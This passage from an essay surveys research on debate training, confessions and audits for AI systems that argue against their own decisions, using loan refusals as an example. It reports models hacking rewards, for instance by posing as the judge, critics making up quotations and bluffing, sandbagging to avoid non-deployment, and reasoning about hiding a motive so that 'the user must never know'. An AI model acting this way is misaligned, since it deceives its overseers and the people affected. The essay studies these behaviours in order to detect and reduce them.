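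The proofs also show only that the payoffs push the prover towards right answers on average, across many questions. They don't establish whether the judge can tell who is right in any one debate. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability. The paper has no training experiments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect its protocol will need loosening before it works with language models.

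### One model as solver and critic

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave the first evidence that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. The judge had to answer questions about a short story that it could see only through the debaters' quotations, so it depended on them heavily. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, removed that handicap and asked whether a critic could stop a model from learning to fool its judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.)

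They used competition mathematics because every problem has a known answer. They used these answers only for measurement and never trained the models in the debate on them. The model they trained was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen.

1. The model, as solver, reasons in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
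2. The same model, as critic, receives the problem and the written solution, but not the private reasoning. It writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads everything and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes that accept its answer. The critic's reward is 1 − r, less a penalty if it went over the word limit.
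5. The algorithm adjusts the one set of weights that both roles share. About half of each batch trains the solver and half trains the critic.

If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Apart from that split, the numbers below are invented to illustrate what each role can learn.

| Solution | Critique | Votes for the solver | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
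|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Vague | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Names the faulty step | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Right | Admits finding no flaw | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Right | Invents a flaw | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

With a vague critic, the wrong solution gets nearly as much reward as the correct one, so training only weakly favors the correct one. When the critic names the faulty step, the wrong solution's reward drops to 0.25, as intended. But the last two rows show that the critic triples its own reward when it invents a flaw in a correct solution, and the scoring discourages this only if the judge recognizes that the flaw is invented.

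### What happened during training

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if its verdicts always match the truth and about 0 if they are no better than chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and right answers it rejects. Suppose the solver gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient and the solver's average reward are both 0.69. If the solver then learns to be more convincing without learning any mathematics, the judge might accept all 70 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The coefficient would fall to 0.39, while the average reward would rise to 0.94.

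Something like this happened when Kenton and colleagues trained the solver without a critic. Its reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell steadily, and its accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver had learned to pose as the judge or the critic in remarks it added to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

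With a critic in the game, the solver did not pick up these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. That peak was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The critic therefore closed

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 45%

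of the gap. The gain of two points is small. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate really has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they concede that this is too confident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important, and that seems right. Someone training a model on tasks without known answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is worth more than one that briefly touches it. The price is slower training.

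Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, which could not reason and had to keep its verdicts under 50 words. The critic then turned to what they call "audacious bluffs", making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. In another experiment, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and the solver ended up about as accurate as usual.

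The reward also overrode instructions to be honest. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and said that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. Early in training, the critic often admitted that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same as under a prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against every solution. A bank that tells its critic to be fair, but trains it on the number of refusals it overturns, should expect the critic to follow the reward rather than the instruction.

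### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a length limit, the critiques kept getting longer until the critic won on almost every problem. The judge tended to side with whoever wrote more, and the critic had learned to exploit this. Accuracy then collapsed. When the judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong solutions both earn the solver almost no reward, so the reward no longer distinguishes between them.

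The critic also has a structural advantage, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. It can adapt its attack to the solution it has seen, whereas the solver has to write something that will survive any attack. Limiting the critic to 150 words was enough to offset this advantage. The limit applied only to what the judge could read, so the critic could still reason privately at any length.

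Kenton and colleagues note that the limit leaves the critic too little room to explain a subtle error, even when a longer explanation would have helped the judge. The critic also became more aggressive under a 150-word limit, using bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the game. Some of its substantive objections pointed to steps that the solver really had skipped. The others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles won a few votes but seldom a majority.

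The earlier opposing case for our loan applicant is 73 words long, so it would fit. A case against a disability decision that depends on three doctors' reports probably would not. An institution could allow one short critique for each disputed finding, but the critic might then learn to increase the number of disputed findings.

Wells and colleagues found a worse form of the problem in a concurrent study, also on mathematics and with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh and emotional terms. In a version with more turns, the critic would first agree that a solution looked right, then attack it in its closing statement, when the solver could no longer answer.

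Part of the reason is that the critic gets a reward for rejection whether or not the solution is wrong. The same is true in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, who point to a different starting point. The model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, and the judging was also easy. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by cutting its reasoning short. In such a setting, a critic has few real errors to find and can improve its score mainly by attacking right answers. The tighter word limits probably matter too, since Kenton's critic came to dominate the game without them.

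Lending could easily resemble the harder case. If nine in ten refusals are sound, a critic that argues against all of them has a real error to point out in only one file in ten. In the other nine, it can gain only by making a weak case look strong.

### Decisions without an answer key

After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they accept that it may lie as long as the solver's answers improve. But an institution that owes people an opposing case needs the critic. If their results carried over to lending, a bank that trained its model this way could make fewer wrong refusals, but its critic could still point applicants to errors that don't exist.

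Training a critic to persuade a judge of the truth can be difficult even when the true answers are known. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned well when its task was to say whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge changed its votes too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn from them. A critic may therefore correctly identify a wrong refusal and still fail to persuade a reviewer, at least if the reviewer is a model like this one.

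In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems without training the debaters. Debate improved the judge's verdicts only when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and replies neither helped nor hurt. They warn against assuming that these results extend to less clear-cut tasks. In mathematics, anyone can test whether a critic meets this condition by checking its judgments against the answers. A bank can do the same for loans it approved, but not for those it refused, which are the decisions an opposing case attacks, because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

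Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble with subjective questions, where they have nothing as firm as a mathematical deduction to tell a sound argument from one that merely sounds right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model judge as a stand-in for the truth in experiments on such questions. This would show whether a weak judge's verdicts drift away from a strong judge's, but it wouldn't reveal faults that both share, such as weighing the same debts differently according to an applicant's religion.

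For some kinds of fault, a bank could create training cases with known errors. It could copy a stranger's default into a clean file, let its model refuse the loan, and reward the critic for questioning that entry. It could also delete the rent payments from a complete file and reward the critic for asking about them. Deducting points for any objection that the file contradicts would discourage padding and bluffs. Because this method would score individual objections instead of the verdict, the critic could do well on a sound refusal without pretending it was unsound. None of these studies tried this on decisions about people. A critic might also learn to spot traces of tampering, such as a default whose format doesn't match the rest of the file, and miss errors that arise naturally.

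Planted errors cover only questions of fact. Whether five years of rent should outweigh an estimate of 0.62 is a matter of judgment, so the bank has no planted answer to check the critic against. To train a critic to argue that point well, the bank would have to rely on a judge's opinion of the argument, and the critic could learn to exploit that judge too.

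## Motives to weaken the case, and rewards that reduce them

A critic rewarded for overturning refusals has reason to exaggerate their faults, while a system that makes the refusals itself may have reason to play those faults down. Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient towards their own work even when they gain nothing by it, and an incentive to be lenient could make this worse. That incentive may come from the system's training, the institution that runs it, or any aims the model has of its own.

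### When training rewards decisions that stand

Suppose the bank trains one model both to decide on loans and to write the opposing cases. It adds two scores together. The first is 1 if the reviewer lets the decision stand and 0 if not, and the second is a mark for the quality of the opposing case. With invented numbers, the average reward might look like this:

| Opposing case | Chance that the refusal stands | Mark for quality | Total |
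|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Strong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The strong case gets twice the mark for quality but earns less in total than the weak one, because it gives the reviewer reasons to reverse the refusal, as it is meant to. Training therefore makes weak cases more common, even though nobody has told the model to hide anything.

The bank could give quality more weight. If it multiplies the mark by w, the strong case wins when

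0.6 + 0.4w > 0.9 + 0.2w

which means that w must be above 1.5. But the necessary weight depends on how much a good case lowers the chance that the refusal stands. If a refusal is plainly wrong, a strong case might cut that chance from 0.9 to 0.1, and w would have to be above 4. A fixed weight is therefore most likely to fail on the files where the applicant most needs a strong case.

Scoring the two outputs separately avoids this problem. The opposing case is then rewarded only for its quality, so a case marked 0.4 earns more than one marked 0.2, whatever the reviewer decides. The decision needs a score that the opposing case can't affect, such as the verdict of a reviewer who has not read it. Otherwise, reasoning that steers the model towards an evasive case could still be rewarded as part of the decision.

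There is some evidence that penalizing a bad answer can also discourage an honest report about it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, gave small models puzzles in which they had to combine four numbers to reach a target. The models had already learned to say when an attempt had failed, and further training scored only the answer. Admissions of failure come with failed attempts, which score badly, so training tends to make the admission less likely along with the rest of the attempt. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, shielding the admission from this penalty raised the share of failures that the models admitted by 0.19 on average.

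Shielding the report does not make it dependable, though. Feng and colleagues repeated the ordinary training 20 times with one model. Across runs, it solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted 26% to 90% of its failures. In one test, they restarted training ten times from the same halfway point, changing only the random sampling that followed, and final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%. Shielding did not reliably narrow the spread in follow-up experiments. A penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed attempts cut it by about half, but somewhat reduced accuracy in the smallest models.

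Not every model family showed such large swings, and number puzzles are very different from lending decisions. Still, a bank that scores only the decisions can't assume that its next model will argue the opposing case as frankly as the last one did, even if both decide equally well.

### An operator that pays for reversals

Appeals take up staff time, and a reversal may also mean paying compensation or getting bad publicity, so the bank has a reason to prefer weak opposing cases. If it tests several versions of its model and deploys the one that leads to the fewest appeals, it may unintentionally select for evasiveness. The bank also designs the scoring, so separate scores protect applicants only if an outsider, such as a regulator, can inspect them.

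A model may also lean towards the interests of whoever it works for without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested this with a fictional company whose chief executive gets a $250,000 bonus if operating income reaches $9.8 million. Eight models recommended how much to cut from research or marketing budgets. In some trials the company was on course to clear the target by $40,000, and in others to miss it by $30,000. Two sentences in the prompt specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

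Models that reported to the chief executive cut 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the company was going to miss the target. The increase was 3.5 points for models that reported to the board and 4.3 points for those that reported to the auditor. There was no such effect for an equipment purchase that did not count towards the bonus. In one trial, the model's reasoning included both that the cut would secure the bonus and that the bonus should not drive the decision. The model then recommended the cut to the chief executive without mentioning either point.

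The evidence is suggestive at best. The gap of 3.8 points between reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the auditor has a p-value of 0.065 on a one-sided test. Three of the eight models showed no significant response to the bonus when they reported to the chief executive, and all eight are now old. A follow-up with four models, all reporting to the chief executive, gives the idea more support. The response was 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's own and 4.2 points when it was a colleague's.

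A bank could easily keep appeal costs and targets out of the critic's instructions, and tell the critic that it reports to the reviewer and not to the lending department. Models that reported to the auditor still responded somewhat to the bonus, so changing the reporting line would probably reduce the problem without removing it.

A model with aims of its own might also weaken a case deliberately. Transformer reports that OpenAI would not expect to notice if its GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse than it could. For now, the more ordinary motives probably matter more. According to *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, current models oversell their work and claim to be finished before they are, but do not yet show a lasting disposition to deceive.

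### Confessions

Asking a model to be frank about itself is not very effective. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of how they would act in described situations with how they acted. The average correlation was 0.04, and models underestimated their own harmful behaviour by 0.19 on average. Most of this underestimate disappeared when they were asked about AI assistants in general. An opposing case concerns a decision already made, which may be easier to report on than a hypothetical one, but models could well show the same reluctance to incriminate themselves.

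OpenAI has tried to train this reluctance away with a method it calls confessions. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which OpenAI tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

1. The model answers a request, and the answer earns a reward for correctness, helpfulness, style and so on.
2. A further message asks the model for a report. It must list every explicit or implied instruction that the answer should have followed, judge whether the answer followed each one, and note any uncertainties or hard judgement calls.
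3. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone.
4. That score affects only the report and never the reward for the answer.

A model that cheats on a programming test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in and keep the proceeds. The researchers used confession training a quarter of the time, on different examples from the ordinary training, according to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter.

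The ML Safety Newsletter also warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train bad behaviour away. Opposing cases carry a similar risk, because a bank will want to learn from the faults they expose. If it retrains its model to avoid every decision criticised in an opposing case, the model again has a reason to soften its criticism. It would be safer to retrain on errors that staff find in a random sample of refusals, regardless of what the opposing cases contained.

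A confession also comes from the same weights as the answer, so training one can affect the other even when the scores are separate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small add-on set of weights that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter cannot change the main model's behaviour. A bank could use this method to train the reporter to write opposing cases without altering the lending decisions.

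### Why honesty might be the easier way to score

A judge that scores confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth will usually pay better. In their example, a model faces a hard programming task with a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer, so cheating earns more. Once it has cheated, an honest confession is easy to write because the model can simply show how it did so. Let v be the chance that the judge verifies an honest confession, and f the chance that it believes a false one. Honesty earns more if

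v > f

If the judge believes half of all false confessions, it must be able to verify more than half of the honest ones. Barak and colleagues expect judges to meet this condition often, because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. They expect verification to be easiest for serious and deliberate misconduct, which tends to leave clear evidence.

An opposing case will often contain some doubts that are harder to verify than others. If the bank's system reports that only a name links the default to our applicant, a judge can confirm this from the file. The judge has no such check on how much her rent payments should count. Suppose the judge accepts a doubt about the payments 40% of the time and accepts "I found no serious weakness" 60% of the time. The model then does better by reporting no serious weakness than by raising the doubt.

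Judges may also be too suspicious. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) had models decide from a checked record whether a source of information was honest. The three large models it tested reliably caught dishonest sources but sometimes judged honest ones dishonest, and the result could depend on irrelevant details, such as which letter stood for "honest". Such a judge would lower both v and f. Honesty could still earn the higher reward, but by an uncertain margin.

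Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a closely related condition by training small models on tasks with an exact checker. In one task, a model reads a short program and either calls it correct, which earns b without any check, or calls it buggy and gives an input on which it fails, which earns r if the checker confirms it. On a buggy program, the answer "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If p is the chance that the model's proof of a bug succeeds, honesty should survive when

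pr / b > 1

When r is 1, this is the same comparison as before, with p replacing v and b replacing f. If p is 0.7, a reward of 0.5 for bluffing gives a ratio of 1.4, so the model should stay honest, but a reward of 0.8 gives 0.875, so it should learn to bluff.

The rule held up well across seven combinations of model and task. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, and in six of the seven combinations, runs with a low enough ratio did end that way. Some runs with a ratio just below 1 recovered because practice made the models better at proving their point before they gave up trying. Bottman and Oblomkov also found that, on logic problems, models that had learned to bluff still distinguished the two kinds of problem internally, even though they had stopped reporting the difference.

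A larger reward for finding faults doesn't always help. At a ratio of 2, two programming models classified 79% and 78% of correct programs as correct, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, they classified only 45% and 52% as correct. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one of the models on buggy programs alone, it stopped classifying any correct program as correct within 30 steps. A bank that trained its critic only on refusals it knew to be wrong could end up with a critic that classifies every refusal as wrong.

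Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving large rewards at first, until the model is good at proving faults, and then reducing them. On the harder logic problems, models trained this way ended up giving the honest verdict 78% to 82% of the time, against 20% to 47% for models trained with the lower reward from the start. This approach might also suit objections that a bank can check against its records.

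### What the confession tests found

OpenAI's most informative experiment used a deliberately weak judge for both the answer and the confession. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. In one letter from a chef, it marked an 11-word sentence "(12)".

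As this trick spread, the judge of the answers caught fewer failures. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. The argument about v and f predicts this result. The judge couldn't reliably find a miscounted sentence without help, but it could confirm one that the model pointed out.

OpenAI also ran a range of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers, a total that includes answers with nothing to confess. That would be 8.8% of its failures if it misbehaved in half of its answers, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them. An applicant who was wrongly refused would care about the share of wrong refusals that go unreported, so a bank should publish that figure rather than the share of all decisions.

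A later, somewhat improved round of training produced better confessions on most tests but apparently worse ones on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. In that test, the model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues reviewed the missed confessions and found that most were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. An admitted error is useful to an applicant whatever caused it, but an auditor who wants to know whether a system is weakening its opposing cases on purpose also needs the system to disclose its motive.

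Almost all of the other missed confessions were due to ambiguous instructions or to the model not noticing its mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a confession has a rigid form, so a model may answer its questions honestly without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

This is a serious limit for our applicant, because the bank's model could truthfully report that it applied every lending rule to the file correctly. The list of uncertainties is the part of a confession most like an opposing case, because the model could note there that it had matched the default to the applicant by name alone. But an instruction to report honestly doesn't give the model any new facts.

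### More honest, or only more thorough

One criticism of the confession results is that they may not show an improvement in honesty. Training can correct a habit of lying only in situations where the model would otherwise have lied, and OpenAI's ordinary training tasks gave the model little reason to lie in its confessions. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before the confession training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions when they examined its mistakes from that stage. The training may have made the model more careful and complete rather than more honest.

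OpenAI's researchers can reply that the model was not just learning to please one judge, because they tested for specific kinds of misbehaviour using different instructions from those the judge had in training. Their best evidence is the sentence-length experiment, in which the model learned to deceive the first judge while becoming franker with the second. But they did not repeat the experiment without confession training, so nobody knows how honest the confessions would have been without it. A thorough confession is worth having in any case, but it remains unclear whether the training would still work on a model with a strong reason to conceal something, as in the invented calculation.

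Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested models under that kind of pressure. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, correctly in half of them, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave the model a secret goal, such as booking only one airline's expensive flights, and told it to keep the goal hidden. When questioned, the original model always denied having such a goal, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. A combined score for detecting goals and avoiding false alarms rose from 0 to 0.98. The trained model was just as likely as the original to pursue the secret goal.

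Two further findings from Li and colleagues affect how a bank should train its system. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model learned to admit wrong answers that the researchers had inserted into the conversation, rather than ones it had been trained to give. The benefit also depended on the admissions matching what the model believed. When the model was confident in a wrong answer to a very hard question, training it to call that answer wrong did little for its honesty elsewhere.

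Training on planted errors may therefore make the model better at spotting doubtful records, but it probably won't make the model more honest, because a model that refused the loan in good faith had no doubt to hide. To train honesty, the bank would need cases where its model refused a loan despite having doubts, and those are much harder to find.

Anthropic's researchers have had mixed results. *Split Personality Training* cites Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary conversation also improved its reports about itself. Across five test settings, the average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%. They also tried to create a specially marked block of text in which the model would always be honest, an idea close to confessions. This worked no better than general honesty training, and the models still lied about the same things in the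 marked block. Some of the models in these tests had been trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving write in *Did you lie?* that such models often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say, so it is hard to tell what such tests measure.

Questioning can also backfire. In experiments described on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, researchers asked a model during training why it complied with requests. The model learned either to answer honestly or to lie, depending on how they worded the questions.

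A small independent replication of OpenAI's sentence-length task used Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. The confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, while most of the answers still contained false word counts. The model never discovered the trick of writing a count after each sentence on its own, so the prompt had to ask for one. A word-counting program scored the confessions, so the replication did not test whether a weak judge is good enough. Most of the false confessions disappeared when the prompt made the model count every word before confessing, which suggests that the model had made them because it did not check.

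In the replication, the model's confessions stayed honest when the prompt said that a reviewer liked confident answers or that failures would count against it. But when the prompt ordered it to claim complete success every time, it confessed honestly to only about 3% of its failures. The model that Li and colleagues trained did admit its secret goal against orders, but it had also become less obedient in general. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, it followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Honesty training may therefore offer little protection against an operator who tells the system to find no faults, at least if the system stays obedient.

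### An honest case and the strongest case

Even if confession training worked perfectly, it would only get the system to report the doubts it really has. The full proposal calls for the strongest opposing case, which is the best argument available to the decision subject and may include objections that the system considers weak.

Another refused applicant might have an accurate file and an estimate of only 0.30. An honest case might be that the system has no serious doubt about the refusal. The strongest case might be that all his missed payments fell during one hospital stay and that he has since found a better job. The strongest case may encourage a hopeless appeal if the system is right about him, but the honest case leaves him with nothing to argue if the system is wrong, and may persuade him to give up.

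The choice therefore depends on how well the system's doubts match its mistakes. Models miss many of their own errors and have no record of much that matters to an applicant, so it seems wrong to limit people to the doubts that a system happens to have. The strongest case should be what the applicant receives, with an honest report as a check on it. No single reward produces both:

| What earns the reward | What the model tends to write | Main weakness |
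|---|---|---|
| The decision standing, plus the quality of the case | A weak case | Good objections cost more than they earn |
| The decision alone | A frank case after one training run, an evasive one after another | Nobody controls which |
| Honesty alone | Its real doubts | Says little when the model is confident and wrong |
| Faults that a checker confirms | Provable errors | Neglects questions of judgement, and invents faults if the pay is too high |
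| Persuading a reviewer | The most convincing case it can make | May include bluffs, as critics in debate training showed |

The last reward comes closest to producing the strongest case. The system could press a weak argument, as a lawyer may, but it should lose marks for making up facts. For example, it could argue that a stay in hospital explains the missed payments only if the file mentions one.

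Training one model to write both documents could make its honest report less reliable. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give some false answers but not to admit them, its accuracy in saying whether its answers were true fell from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. The damage might be smaller here, because arguing a weak point differs from stating a falsehood. Still, a bank would be wise to use separate weights for the honest report, as *Split Personality Training* does, or a second model for the advocacy.

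In the honest report, the system could then rate how much weight it gives to each objection in the strongest case. The reviewer should probably not see these ratings before ruling. The bank's model can't use rent payments, so it might rate our applicant's best argument as weak, and a reviewer might dismiss the argument for that reason. The ratings would be more useful to auditors, who could compare them with the results of many appeals. If objections rated as weak often succeed, the ratings are a poor guide to the system's errors, and the honest report alone would have failed the applicants who won with those objections. Nobody appears to have tried this arrangement.

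## Testing whether the case has been weakened

Suppose an AI system refuses an application, and its case against the refusal contains only one weak objection. The refusal may be sound, or the system may have missed a fault, or found one and left it out. The applicant can't tell which from the document alone. A missed fault calls for a better critic, while an omitted one calls for a change in the system's training or instructions.

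### An audit with planted defects

An auditor can tell whether a system missed a fault or left it out by planting the faults herself. In a hypothetical audit, she takes 100 carefully checked loan files and puts one defect in each, such as someone else's debt or an income with a digit missing. She chooses defects that turn an approval into a refusal, so she knows every refusal is wrong. The bank's system refuses the loans and writes the case it would normally publish against each refusal. She then gives the same model each file and refusal in a fresh session and asks neutrally for any errors or doubts, without mentioning appeals or the bank's interests.

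In the neutral sessions, the model identifies 80 of the 100 defects. Its published cases include only 56 of those 80 and none of the other 20.

| Result | Defects |
|---|---|
| Named in the neutral session and in the published case | 56 |
| Named in the neutral session but left out of the published case | 24 |
| Not found in either | 20 |

The published cases leave out 44 of the 100 defects, but reading them alone doesn't show why. Comparing them with the defects the model could name shows that it failed to find 20 and left out 24 that it had found. The omission rate is therefore 24 out of 80, or 30%. Dividing by 100 instead would make a model that found fewer defects look more candid, even if it left out the same share of what it found.

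The 30% is an estimate based on 80 known defects, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 41%. A model's output also varies between sessions. If the model listed only 72 of the same 80 defects in a second neutral session, chance could explain about 8 of the 24 omissions. The auditor should therefore run the neutral session more than once.

She can then look for the cause by changing one feature of the bank's instructions at a time. If the missing defects reappear when she lifts a 150-word limit, the model probably left them out for lack of space. If they reappear when she removes a sentence about the cost of appeals, the bank has a more serious problem.

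### Faults that models detect but don't mention

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured a similar omission in product recommendations. It gave models 4,623 requests with a planted fault. In one, a user wants a book with type larger than 12 point, but the product data don't include type size. The model should point this out rather than recommend a book and make up the size.

Seven of the models returned their reasoning as well as their answers, and three model judges checked both for signs that the model had detected the fault. When the reasoning showed that a model had detected the fault, its final answer did not mention it 26.9% of the time (6,625 responses). This rate ranged from 20% for GPT-5.5 to 31% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

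The type of fault made a much larger difference. Models left out 12.5% of the faults they had detected when a request depended on information outside the data, and 22.7% when it contradicted itself or the data. When the request lacked information needed to make a choice, they left out 73.2%. This last type most resembles the missing evidence in an opposing case. If the pattern carries over to lending, a system could note in its reasoning that the file has no rent record and still not tell the applicant. But these models were recommending films and sports equipment, and nobody had asked them to argue against their own decisions.

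The omissions may not be deliberate. The task gave the models no obvious reason to hide anything, and people often make vague requests. Chen and colleagues observe that models tend to treat missing details as a normal part of what users want. A model may notice that a detail is missing, fill it in with a reasonable guess and not mention it. Long reasoning may also make a model more likely to leave its doubts out of the answer. Among the 10% of responses with the shortest reasoning, models identified the fault in their reasoning 69% of the time and in their answers 56% of the time. Among the 10% with the longest reasoning, the figures were 70% and 39%, although difficult requests may partly explain the wider gap.

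*RPCBench* also includes sound requests as a control. In 400 pairs, each with one faulty and one sound version of a request, the models flagged 49% of the faulty versions but only 0.55% of the sound ones. Our auditor should likewise include undamaged copies of her files. Otherwise, a model that raised fifty doubts about every applicant would seem to find nearly all the planted defects.

Some omissions look deliberate. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives examples in which researchers inserted a decision into a model's reasoning to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists. The model left him off and, when it had to justify the list, reasoned that it needed a defensible explanation to mask its real motive and that "the user must never know." Because the researchers had supplied the motive, this is evidence that models can conceal a reason, but not of how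 often they do so unprompted.

A reader of a model's reasoning could also miss internal signs of error that don't appear in the text. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether an attempt at a problem will succeed. After only the first step of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.79 for one model and 0.69 for another, where 0.5 is guessing. A bank could use such a signal to choose which refusals to review more closely. But the signal should not be counted as a fault the model left out, because it can suggest that something is wrong without identifying the stranger's default.

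### Tests on real refusals

Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the auditor also needs tests for ordinary refusals, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

One test is to give the same file, rules and refusal to an independent opponent, either a person or another developer's model. If the opponent raises a valid objection that the published case lacks, a neutral session can show whether the bank's own model could have raised it too. This second check is needed because an outside model may just be the better reviewer, as seemed partly true in the cross-model experiment described earlier. If neither finds anything, the refusal is more likely to be sound, though similar models can miss the same faults.

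The auditor can also test the reversal criteria by rerunning the decision with each one met. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim directly verifiable when running the model settles whether it is true. "We would approve you without this default" is directly verifiable in this sense, but "the default weighed most heavily" isn't. The result is inconclusive if the edit creates an impossible case or changes several relevant things at once. For example, deleting a default but leaving its amount in the applicant's total debts creates a file that no real person could have.

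A criterion that fails this test may be an honest mistake, since the models that Mayne and colleagues tested often misjudged what would change their decisions, even though they had no apparent reason to mislead. The auditor should therefore compare the published criteria with those the model gives in a neutral session. If the published criteria are consistently stricter, she has evidence that the model weakened the case.

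Criteria can also be individually accurate but not enough to get anyone approved. Arunkumar proves that changing the facts an explanation cites can reverse a refusal only if they include at least one fact from every independent reason for it. Someone refused on three independent grounds will still be refused if their case challenges only two. Refusals on more than one ground may be common. In Arunkumar's version of the US student aid rules, 3,246 of the 3,428 combinations of facts that lead to refusal involve at least two grounds.

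The auditor should therefore also rerun the decision with all the published criteria met at once. Where software can't do this, she can ask a strong model to judge whether acting on the case would work. This method exposed many failures in Arunkumar's tests.

Successful appeals provide another check. If an applicant wins on a ground that her opposing case did not mention, the auditor can give the model the original file in a neutral session. If the model identifies the ground, the published case left out something the model could find. If it doesn't, and the ground was in the file, the model missed it. If the ground was never in the file, as with our applicant's rent, its absence from the case suggests that the system collected too little information from her.

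People mostly appeal on grounds they know about, so the better a system hides a fault, the less likely this test is to catch it. Someone therefore also has to review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

### Checking what the case leaves out

An auditor with limited time will be tempted to check only the objections that a case contains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show how this can reward silence. In their setting, a model reports how much each fact influenced its decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor changes a fact several times, sees how often the decision flips, and penalises the model by the square of the difference between this share and its report. If p is the report, Δ the true influence and n the number of reruns, the average penalty for a fact she checks is

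(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term is there because a few reruns give only a rough estimate of Δ, so even an honest report usually loses something.

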